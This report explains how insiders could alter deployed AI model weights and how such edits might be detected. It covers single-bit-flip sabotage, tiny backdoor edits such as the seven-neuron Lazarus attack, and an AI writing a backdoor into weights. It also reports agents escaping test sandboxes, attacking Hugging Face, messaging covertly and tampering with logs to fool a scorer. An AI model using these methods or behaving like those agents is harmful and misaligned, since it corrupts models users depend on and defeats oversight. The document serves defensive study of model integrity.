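# Detecting small unauthorized changes to deployed AI model weights by insiders

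## What is being checked, and who could change it?

A large language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. An AI company tests one version of the weights, approves it for release, and runs copies of it on many machines to answer users. Detecting unauthorized changes to deployed weights means checking whether the weights on those machines still correspond to the approved version. This is hardest when the culprit is an insider, a person or AI agent with legitimate access that allows them to alter the weights or the systems that load them.

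A checkpoint is a saved file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights. The audited weights are the version that the company tested and approved. The served weights are those in the memory of the accelerators (the specialized chips, usually GPUs, that run the model) when the model answers a user's request. Getting from the audited weights to the served weights involves several programs and quite a few people.

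### Weights, tokens and log probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it passes the tokens so far through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights, and arrives at one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often.

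The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability p_i, measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.6 and another 0.3, their log probabilities differ by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Their logits differ by the same amount, because both probabilities share a denominator. Comparing log probabilities can reveal much smaller changes than comparing answers, because log probabilities change whenever the logits do, whereas greedily decoded text changes only when a shift is large enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens.

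### From the audited weights to the served weights

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes, is a public example of this path. Companies that keep their weights secret presumably use their own versions of the same steps.

Training ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. DeepSeek's file listing for V4-Pro shows a checkpoint split into dozens of files, called shards, of 13.9 gigabytes each. If a company tests and approves a checkpoint, its contents are the audited weights. Anyone with write access to the checkpoint's storage can change the weights, and a change made before testing becomes part of the version the company approves.

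Quantization stores weights in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. NVIDIA (2026) applied it to the August 2026 release of V4-Pro, which has 1.65 trillion weights, converting the linear layers in its "expert" blocks to a 4-bit format. Scores moved slightly in both directions. The model went from 88.51 to 88.42 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 96.49 to 98.25 on a test of telecom customer service, and from 51.39 to 50.69 on a hard test of command-line work. Four of the six benchmarks were run only once per version, so some of this variation is chance. No score changed by as much as two points despite the scale of this authorized rewrite, so benchmark scores would not easily distinguish it from an unauthorized edit with a similar effect.

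Quantization also gives insiders a convenient opportunity to tamper with the weights. The conversion job is designed to change the approved weights, and whoever controls its script or settings controls the output. A digest (the short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file) of the original cannot match the quantized file, even without tampering.

Engineers may also convert a checkpoint from one file layout to another. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation calculates the size of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4-Pro, as 285 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or about 570 gigabytes. One export in August 2026 produced 46 shards with 35,020 named arrays of numbers, and deliberately left out 34,167 companion arrays that hold quantization scales. The recorded checks cover the names of the arrays, the number formats, the completeness of the shards and whether the model reloads. Two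 separate processes also had to produce the same next token. The records show an exact comparison of values only for three routing tables. These checks are sensible for finding a broken conversion, but a careful insider's edit would leave every name and format unchanged.

The shards then go to storage near the accelerators, where someone with deployment access could replace them. When the server starts, a loading program reads the shards and spreads the weights across several chips (eight in NVIDIA's instructions for the quantized V4-Pro). From then on, the server uses the copy of the weights in memory. A doctored loading program, or a process with enough privilege on the machine, can change that copy without changing the files on disk.

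### Changes that leave the weight files alone

A deployed model's behavior can change even when its weights don't. The company normally places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text, and changing it can change how the assistant behaves. Sampling settings such as temperature affect which tokens are chosen from the same probabilities. The template that wraps each request can also change the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the template for one Llama model inserts the current date. As a result, test runs that straddled midnight appeared to diverge between GPUs by up to 37.6%, when they would otherwise not have diverged at all.

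An adapter is more like a weight edit. It is a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of the main ones, which stay frozen. NVIDIA's engineers trained one for V4-Flash and saved it in a separate checkpoint that loads after the base model. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, lets operators add adapters to a running server, but its developers warn against using the feature in production outside an "isolated, fully trusted environment". With an adapter loaded, every file of the base model would still pass inspection, but the weights that produce the answer would differ from the audited ones.

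The inference code, which covers everything from request routing to the compiler, can also affect a model's answers. Bugs in it degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). The same open weights also perform differently when different companies host them, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) links to templates, quantization and serving software. A check on the weight files will miss all of these changes, while a check on behavior may catch them without showing which one occurred.

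### Why the same weights give different numbers

The same prompt can produce different log probabilities on different runs even when nobody has changed anything, and every behavioral check has to allow for this variation. A fixed random seed removes the randomness of sampling but leaves numerical differences in place (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

The numerical differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250. Because of rounding, the order of additions affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Each logit depends on many long sums.

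*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, found that the order varies in language models mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip) split up their sums differently depending on how many requests share the batch. The numbers computed for one user therefore depend on how busy the server is. The popular explanation, that thousands of parallel threads finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for these models, since the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits a thousand times in a row. Horace He also sent one question about Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens.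 At the 103rd, 992 responses went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

Differences in hardware add more variation. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, at least two of the GPU types gave different text on 31% to 100% of problems. The gap between the top two tokens' log probabilities shifted by a median of 0.063 nats from one GPU type to another. That gap is typically 4 to 19 nats, but at about 1% of positions it is within 0.1 nats of a tie, so a thousand-token answer has around ten positions where a change of GPU could flip the choice of token. After the first flip, the two texts diverge. This matters for real services, since Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, each with its own optimizations, according to a statement quoted by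 Willison (2025).

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined probabilities rather than text, running each test prompt 50 times alongside other random prompts. For about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across runs; for roughly 1%, the variation reached 5%. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but softmax converts equal changes in logits into unequal changes in probability. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability at a rate of p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A shift of 0.063 nats takes a probability of 0.5 to about 0.516, but takes 0.99 only to 0.9906. A tiny weight edit also acts through the logits, so it would show most clearly in the uncertain tokens, where the noise is also greatest.

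Some of the noise is avoidable. Horace He got 1,000 identical answers by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate timing test, the better version of this approach was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order across GPU types as well and cut the divergence to at most 0.08% of problems, but they could not use the chips' fastest arithmetic units. Without such measures, whoever runs a check must set a threshold above the noise or accept a high false-positive rate, wrongly flagging a large share of unaltered models. Repeated queries can average away some of the noise from batching, but not a constant difference between two types of chip.

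### Integrity and the IAPS threat model

Model weights keep their integrity if no one alters them without authority, and their confidentiality if no one discloses them. Copying the weights breaches only confidentiality, while editing them in place breaches only integrity. Network monitoring has some chance of catching the theft of V4-Flash in its 2-byte form, because the thief must move 570 gigabytes out of a data center, whereas an insider who edits the weights in place moves no data out.

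Confidentiality has had more attention than integrity. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point to the RAND Corporation's work on weight theft and find no equivalent framework for integrity. They divide integrity attacks into two kinds. Sabotage degrades a model, for example by making it less capable or making it waste computing power. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because performance monitoring and benchmarks reveal it. In a shorter essay, Banerjee adds that some sabotage could hurt real work without lowering benchmark scores.

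Subversion varies in severity. A systematic political bias shows up across many topics, so evaluators can find it by asking enough questions. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present, so testing can miss it. As Banerjee explains, a trigger that fires in many contexts does more damage but is more likely to go off during testing, so an attacker who chooses an obscure one lowers that risk but reaches fewer targets. The most severe form is a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for someone without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet do this, but expected that later ones might.

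Their ranking of attack routes is more debatable. They put poisoned training data first and direct edits to the weights lower, because direct edits leave clear traces. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which is visible in the weights themselves, and adding random noise, which raises the model's error sharply above the level logged in training. These are crude edits, and the argument does not obviously cover a small edit chosen for its effect, or a quantized served copy that has no logged error to compare with. Banerjee also suspects that developers in a hurry skip the comparison.

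The report singles out one attack on finished weights, the model swap, as a real concern. In a model swap, someone trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model with it, which defeats every safeguard on the training data. A swapped system prompt is a related concern because it could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

### The insiders

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as someone who betrays the trust given to them through potentially harmful conduct. They note that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Britain's National Protective Security Authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it widened the term to anyone who has or had authorized access or knowledge. The wider definition suits designing checks, because nobody knows in advance who will betray that trust.

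Engineers and researchers have the most direct access. Training staff can change checkpoints and training data, while deployment staff can change the conversion scripts, the stored shards, the loading program and, with administrator rights, the memory of the serving machines. Few people need all of this access, and separating the roles limits a lone insider to one part of the path from training to serving. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They consider prosecution a partial deterrent, but know of no court case that has tested US computer-crime law against an authorized employee who subverts a model.

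A recruited or coerced employee has the same access as one acting alone, but more support. Martin and Mercer consider insiders directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, the most dangerous kind. In a model swap, the outsiders build the poisoned weights, and the employee only has to put the files in place.

AI agents are now among those who could change a model's weights. Companies use their own models to write code and intend to automate research with them. Banerjee and Aarne treat a misaligned agent (one with goals its developers did not intend) as having the same access to training infrastructure and data as a human insider. They worry most that such an agent would tamper with the training of its successor. In deployment, what an agent can change depends on its permissions, and one that works with an engineer's credentials can alter whatever the engineer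 can.

Executives may never open a weight file, but they can get access to nearly everything through other people. They often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence any internal review of it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each deployment and that someone independent check the deployed model against the approved checkpoint. These measures constrain an engineer acting alone far more than they constrain a chief executive to whom all the approvers report.

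## Have live AI systems been changed without authority, and how was it found out?

Employees and AI agents have altered AI companies' systems without authority several times since 2024. The best-documented cases involve system prompts, training jobs and evaluation settings rather than a deployed model's weights, but they still show who noticed the changes, how quickly, and what the companies' own checks missed.

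### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. X users spotted the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as they pointed it out. It is unclear how long the line had been live. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", which seems generous, since one employee had changed what a live chatbot told the public without approval and it was outsiders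 who caught it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone got around xAI's review process for prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including a question about how often HBO's streaming service had changed its name. X users posted screenshots that day. The behavior stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining it. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. xAI did not say what happened to whoever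 was responsible.

xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not modify Grok's prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, and this time xAI blamed a bad update rather than a rogue employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account, in which a change to code upstream of the chatbot added obsolete instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on July 7. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Staff saw undesired responses on the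 morning of July 8 and began investigating, but the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. Staff then found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. xAI removed the obsolete code, reworked the surrounding system and said it would publish the new prompt.

The July case shows a limit of publishing prompts. Readers can check the text a company posts, but the model receives something different if other code adds lines later.

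### Interference with training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had a case closer to tampering with a model itself. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team that August for maliciously interfering with the training jobs of a research project. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models, and that rumors of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

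According to the company, someone whose job gave them access carried out the sabotage during training, and it never reached users. The announcement gave little detail about how long the interference lasted or how colleagues discovered it, so it is almost no help in judging how well the company's checks worked.

### Anthropic's accidental test of detection

In August 2025, three infrastructure bugs changed Claude's answers while Anthropic's engineers believed they were serving the same models as before. This makes the episode a good natural experiment. Nobody had attacked Claude or was trying to hide the problem, and the company had every reason to find it.

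The largest fault began on August 5, when a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025), written by Sam McAllister, puts the initial share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, after 30 days, and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

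Two more bugs appeared in late August on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. Anthropic rolled back the change that caused this on September 2. The other bug made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes drop the top one. Whether it occurred depended on which operations ran nearby, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

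Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

The small share of affected requests must have made detection harder too. Suppose a company sends a 1,000-question benchmark through its live service, and the model normally gets 90% right. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong, the model loses about four correct answers, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error on such a test is about 0.95 points, so nobody would notice the drop. At 16%, the loss would be closer to 8 points, which would be hard to miss, but only if the test ran at the right time and used the same routing as users' requests. One of Anthropic's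 remedies was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing fault.

User complaints did not quickly reveal the cause either. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately suspect the traffic change. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The controls are justified, but they would also make an insider's changes to a model harder to detect.

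In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it identify and isolate the bugs. It promised more sensitive tests and better debugging tools in addition to the continuous evaluations, and it added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and thought the company was simply relying more on evaluations.

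This episode weakens Banerjee and Aarne's view that sabotage is relatively easy to detect because benchmarks reveal it. Here the benchmarks missed a serious loss of quality even though no saboteur was involved. An edit to the weights on every server would be easier to measure than this fault, because it would affect every request rather than a small fraction of them. But an insider could edit the weights on only a few servers, or choose an effect less conspicuous than Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence.

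In spring 2026, users again noticed a problem before tests did, when Claude Code got worse after three changes that Anthropic had authorized. The company described them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, deliberately trading quality for speed, and it reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to improve efficiency by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's internal use of the product all missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

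The third change is the most relevant to small edits. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction of about two dozen words to Claude Code's system prompt, limiting the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They reverted the instruction on April 20. So the evaluation that detected the damage wasn't in the set the company ran before release. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set for every change to the system prompt, and has built tools to make such changes easier to audit.

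### OpenAI's agents and the alert of July 19

In July 2026, AI agents made unauthorized changes at OpenAI. The company was testing several models on a hard cybersecurity benchmark when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents targeted its own networks from July 13 to 19 and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "AI #195" (November 2026), OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

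A security monitor detected the activity that same day, when it flagged unusual calls involving credentials. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21. Detection was much slower when measured from May 12, when the agents left their first unauthorized message for one another. An internal team saw some of this messaging and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know about the messaging or understand its significance. The company learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only about a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

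Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, so the account of July 19 comes only from OpenAI. For the period they covered, the outside investigators found that agents had put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. This suggests that integrity checks are less reliable when they depend on records the suspect can edit.

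OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. Afterwards, it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs, tightened access to model weights and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

These agents weren't quite ordinary insiders, since they started with limited access and got the rest by breaking in. This probably helped expose them, because the alert was about odd use of credentials. An engineer, or an agent with an engineer's permissions, who changed the same settings through a normal account might not have triggered it.

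### Has an insider altered a deployed model's weights?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an insider altering the weights of a deployed frontier model, and two papers that argue for closer monitoring don't cite one either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) warns that an insider could slip a backdoor into a served model, but the precedents it gives are Grok's three prompt incidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, adds Anthropic's bugs. The researchers would presumably have cited a real weight edit if they had known of one, since it would have supported their argument, but two papers are not an exhaustive search.

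Even a thorough search that found no cases of tampered weights would be weak evidence that none exist. People discovered the changes to Claude and Grok mostly because the results were bizarre or annoying, or because someone could read the offending line in plain English. Changes to weights can't be read that way, and a model with a backdoor may behave normally until the trigger appears.

Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. The 2025 team monitored public services from outside and flagged 37 suspected changes of unknown cause. It asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Most of the 37 were probably routine updates, but an outsider cannot tell. Legal duties to report incidents only partly fill this gap in disclosure.

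The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no insider has made such an edit. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it has happened somewhere, and that an edit would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no case should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If an edit would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the true rate, but 90% looks far too high for an edit designed to go unnoticed, given that Anthropic took a month to fix a fault that it wasn't hiding and that its customers were complaining about.

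## How small can a harmful change to the weights be?

Flipping one bit can ruin a language model with 14 billion weights. Hiding a new behavior in a model that otherwise works normally seems to take a larger edit, but one published example changed only about one weight in 95,000. Nobody knows how small an edit could give a model a lasting hidden loyalty.

### Why a single bit can matter

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. In the 16-bit format called FP16, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction. For ordinary values, the weight is:

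(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the example of a weight of 0.5. In FP16, its exponent bits are 01110, or 14, which gives 2^−1. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.500488. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the first one would change 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38.

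Every token passes through the same weights, so one bad weight can affect every answer. Each layer adds its results to a running vector, the list of numbers that represents a token as it moves through the model. If one entry in that vector is enormous, later layers can shrink the others to almost nothing when they rescale it.

Flipping a single bit can disable a model without making the changed weight unusually large. Guo and colleagues only allowed flips that kept the weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, so a search for extreme values would find nothing. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In BF16, one flip cut every model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from between 53% and 77% to 0%. These are the most damaging results from three runs, each scored on 100 questions, so they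 show what the worst bit can do. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models had evidently stopped giving valid answers. The damage also extended beyond the test used to find the bit, with Qwen3-8B falling from 62% to 0% on grade-school math problems.

Earlier attacks on language models needed a few more bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes one that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. An older attack on an image classifier, ResNet-18, needed 13 flips to reduce its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

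Storing weights as 8-bit integers somewhat limits the damage from flipping a single bit. Typically, each weight is a whole number from −127 to 127 multiplied by a scale shared across the array. Flipping one bit changes the whole number by at most 128, so the weight changes by at most about the size of the largest weight in the array. Even so, Guo and colleagues found that flipping one bit in an 8-bit weight was enough to push accuracy below chance in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test they tried.

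### Most single flips do much less

Guo and colleagues were looking for the most damaging bit. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give a better idea of how much the damage varies from bit to bit. For each of three models, they took the top 64 bits from each of five published methods for picking vulnerable bits and flipped them one at a time, for a total of 960 tests. All the weights were stored as 8-bit integers.

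The number of flipped bits is a poor guide to the damage. In 747 of the 960 tests, the model lost less than a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU questions. It lost half or more in 125 tests, of which 120 were on Mistral-7B, three on Gemma-2-2B and two on Llama-2-7B. Some method had picked out the flipped bits as dangerous, so a random flip would presumably do even less damage. Guo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 500 sign-bit flips left a small Qwen model at 94% on a sentiment test.

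Accuracy also understates some of the harm. One method's flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 8.43 to at least 1,000 in 61 of 64 cases, although almost all of these flips reduced its accuracy by less than half. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so this is a rise from about 2.1 nats per token to at least 6.9. Other flips made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions while barely changing its accuracy.

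Much of this research is about Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. The attacker can't flip just any bit, since only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, according to a figure cited in *ROBBIN* (2026). But insiders with write access can set any weight to any value, so the physical difficulty of Rowhammer is no protection against them. These results still show how little an insider has to change.

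### Wrecking a model versus hiding a behavior

A model that scores 0% on everything is useless, and its users would notice within minutes. Breaking a model this way is sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's terms, whereas subversion requires the model to keep working.

Some single-bit changes make a model produce harmful content but seem to damage it too obviously to count as covert subversion. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped single bits in compressed model files. They reported harmful content in 91.2% of samples when they flipped bits selected for that effect, but average accuracy after those flips was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips.

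Sabotage can be harder to notice than this. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes bit flips that lower a model's performance on tasks while its text stays fluent. *TFL* (2026) covers flips aimed at particular outputs. Earlier attacks on language models mostly lacked this kind of control.

Changing a single bit can put a backdoor in an image classifier. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, flipped one bit in full-precision networks. The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time on average across four image datasets, and ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the idea to quantized classifiers.

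Findings about how small a backdoor can be in a classifier may not hold for language models. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a backdoor only has to change one choice. A harmful response from a language model usually takes several tokens in the right order, and the model must also keep writing normally about everything else.

### Seven neurons in an 8-billion-weight model

In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe an attack called Lazarus that meets both requirements with a very small edit. Their main target was Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model built for command-line work. They changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer and left every other weight and all of the inference code alone. They list an insider with write access to the weights before deployment among the possible attackers.

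A neuron in this kind of layer calculates a single number from the running vector and uses it to add something back to the vector. It has three lists of weights, two for reading the vector and one for writing to it, and each list is as long as the vector. NVIDIA built the model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the dimensions here come from Qwen3-8B's published configuration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also uses Qwen3-8B as its baseline. The running vector has 4,096 entries, and there are 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each. Each layer has about 193 million weights, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add another 1.24 billion, for a total of 8.19 billion.

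7 neurons × 3 lists × 4,096 weights = 86,016 weights

86,016 ÷ 8.19 billion ≈ 0.00105%

At two bytes per weight, the edit covers 172 kilobytes of a 16.4-gigabyte model.

When the trigger was present, the edited model produced the planned output in at least 98.8% of test cases. When the trigger was absent, it produced that output in none of the more than 2,100 test cases run for each of two kinds of trigger. This is good evidence that accidental activation is rare, but by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. A popular service could reach that many conversations in seconds, so an attacker would still run some risk of exposure.

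The edit mostly preserved the model's behavior on inputs without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues measured the change on these inputs using KL divergence, the average difference between the original and edited models' log probabilities, weighted by the original model's probabilities. It was 0.018 nats, and a more carefully fitted version of the edit reduced it to 0.0022. If the original model gave two possible tokens a 50% chance each, a divergence of 0.0022 would mean moving one of them to about 53%. These divergences are averages, so some predictions will have changed more.

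The attack was less reliable on a larger model. With six neurons edited in Qwen3.6-27B, the basic version succeeded 51.0% of the time and the more carefully fitted one 83.7%. Zeng and colleagues call their two larger models "equally vulnerable", which seems overstated given these figures. They measured success by feeding in recorded text and checking what the models would predict next, and they acknowledge that it would help to test triggered models that are generating text and acting freely.

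Lazarus needs roughly one neuron for each token of output, which the attacker must choose in advance. A small edit to a chatbot would therefore limit the attacker to a short phrase. But if the model is an agent that can run programs, a short output can be a command, and the harm then depends more on the agent's permissions than on the size of the edit.

According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the core idea on its own in February 2026, while running as a coding agent. An AI agent with access to weights might therefore not need a human expert to tell it what to change.

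### Low-rank updates and fine-tuning

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A rank-one update replaces a matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. For one of the 12,288 × 4,096 matrices in Qwen3-8B, the two lists contain 16,384 numbers in total, but the update can change all 50.3 million entries in the matrix. It takes fewer numbers to specify than the Lazarus edit but can change nearly 600 times as many entries. A low-rank update is the sum of a few rank-one updates. Many adapters are low-rank updates, and an operator can merge one into the main weights.

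Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, state one chosen falsehood. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, and the company uploaded it to Hugging Face to show how easily a doctored model could spread.

Methods can be compared more fairly when each puts the same backdoor into the same model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights. They trained clean versions of the model to sort news articles into four categories, then added a backdoor that made it choose one particular category whenever the trigger was present. Fine-tuning all the weights changed 99.84% of them, a low-rank fine-tune changed 96.66% once merged into the model, and a direct edit by OpenAI's GPT-6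 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%. All three backdoors worked on all 1,710 triggered test articles.

The full fine-tune changed over 4,000 times as many weights as the direct edit, but it was no more effective and reduced accuracy slightly more. GPT-6 Astra made its edit from the weights and written instructions, without running the target model. None of the four other AI models in the study succeeded on all three target networks. Changing six weights was enough for one of the targets, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

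The table lists the main results roughly in order of the number of weights changed. Zeng and colleagues do not give that number for GPT-J-6B.

| Change | Model | Weights changed | Effect | Did normal behavior survive? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, worst case | Seven language models, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 1 | MMLU accuracy fell from 53–77% to 0% | No | Guo and colleagues |
| One bit, 960 tests | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B | 1 | Accuracy at least halved in 125 tests | Mostly, in 747 tests | Wang, Larson and colleagues |
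| One bit | Image classifiers | 1 | Backdoor worked 99.6% of the time | Yes, average loss 0.06% | Li and colleagues |
| Three bits | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | Up to 3 | Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 0% | No | Karamat and colleagues |
| Seven neurons | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 86,016 (0.00105%) | Backdoor worked at least 98.8% of the time | Mostly | Zeng and colleagues |
| Direct edit | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 (0.02%) | Backdoor worked 100% of the time | Yes, accuracy 94.8% to 94.5% | Wang, Lu and Li |
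| Rank-one update | GPT-J-6B | Not given | One chosen falsehood | Yes, on standard benchmarks | Zeng and colleagues |
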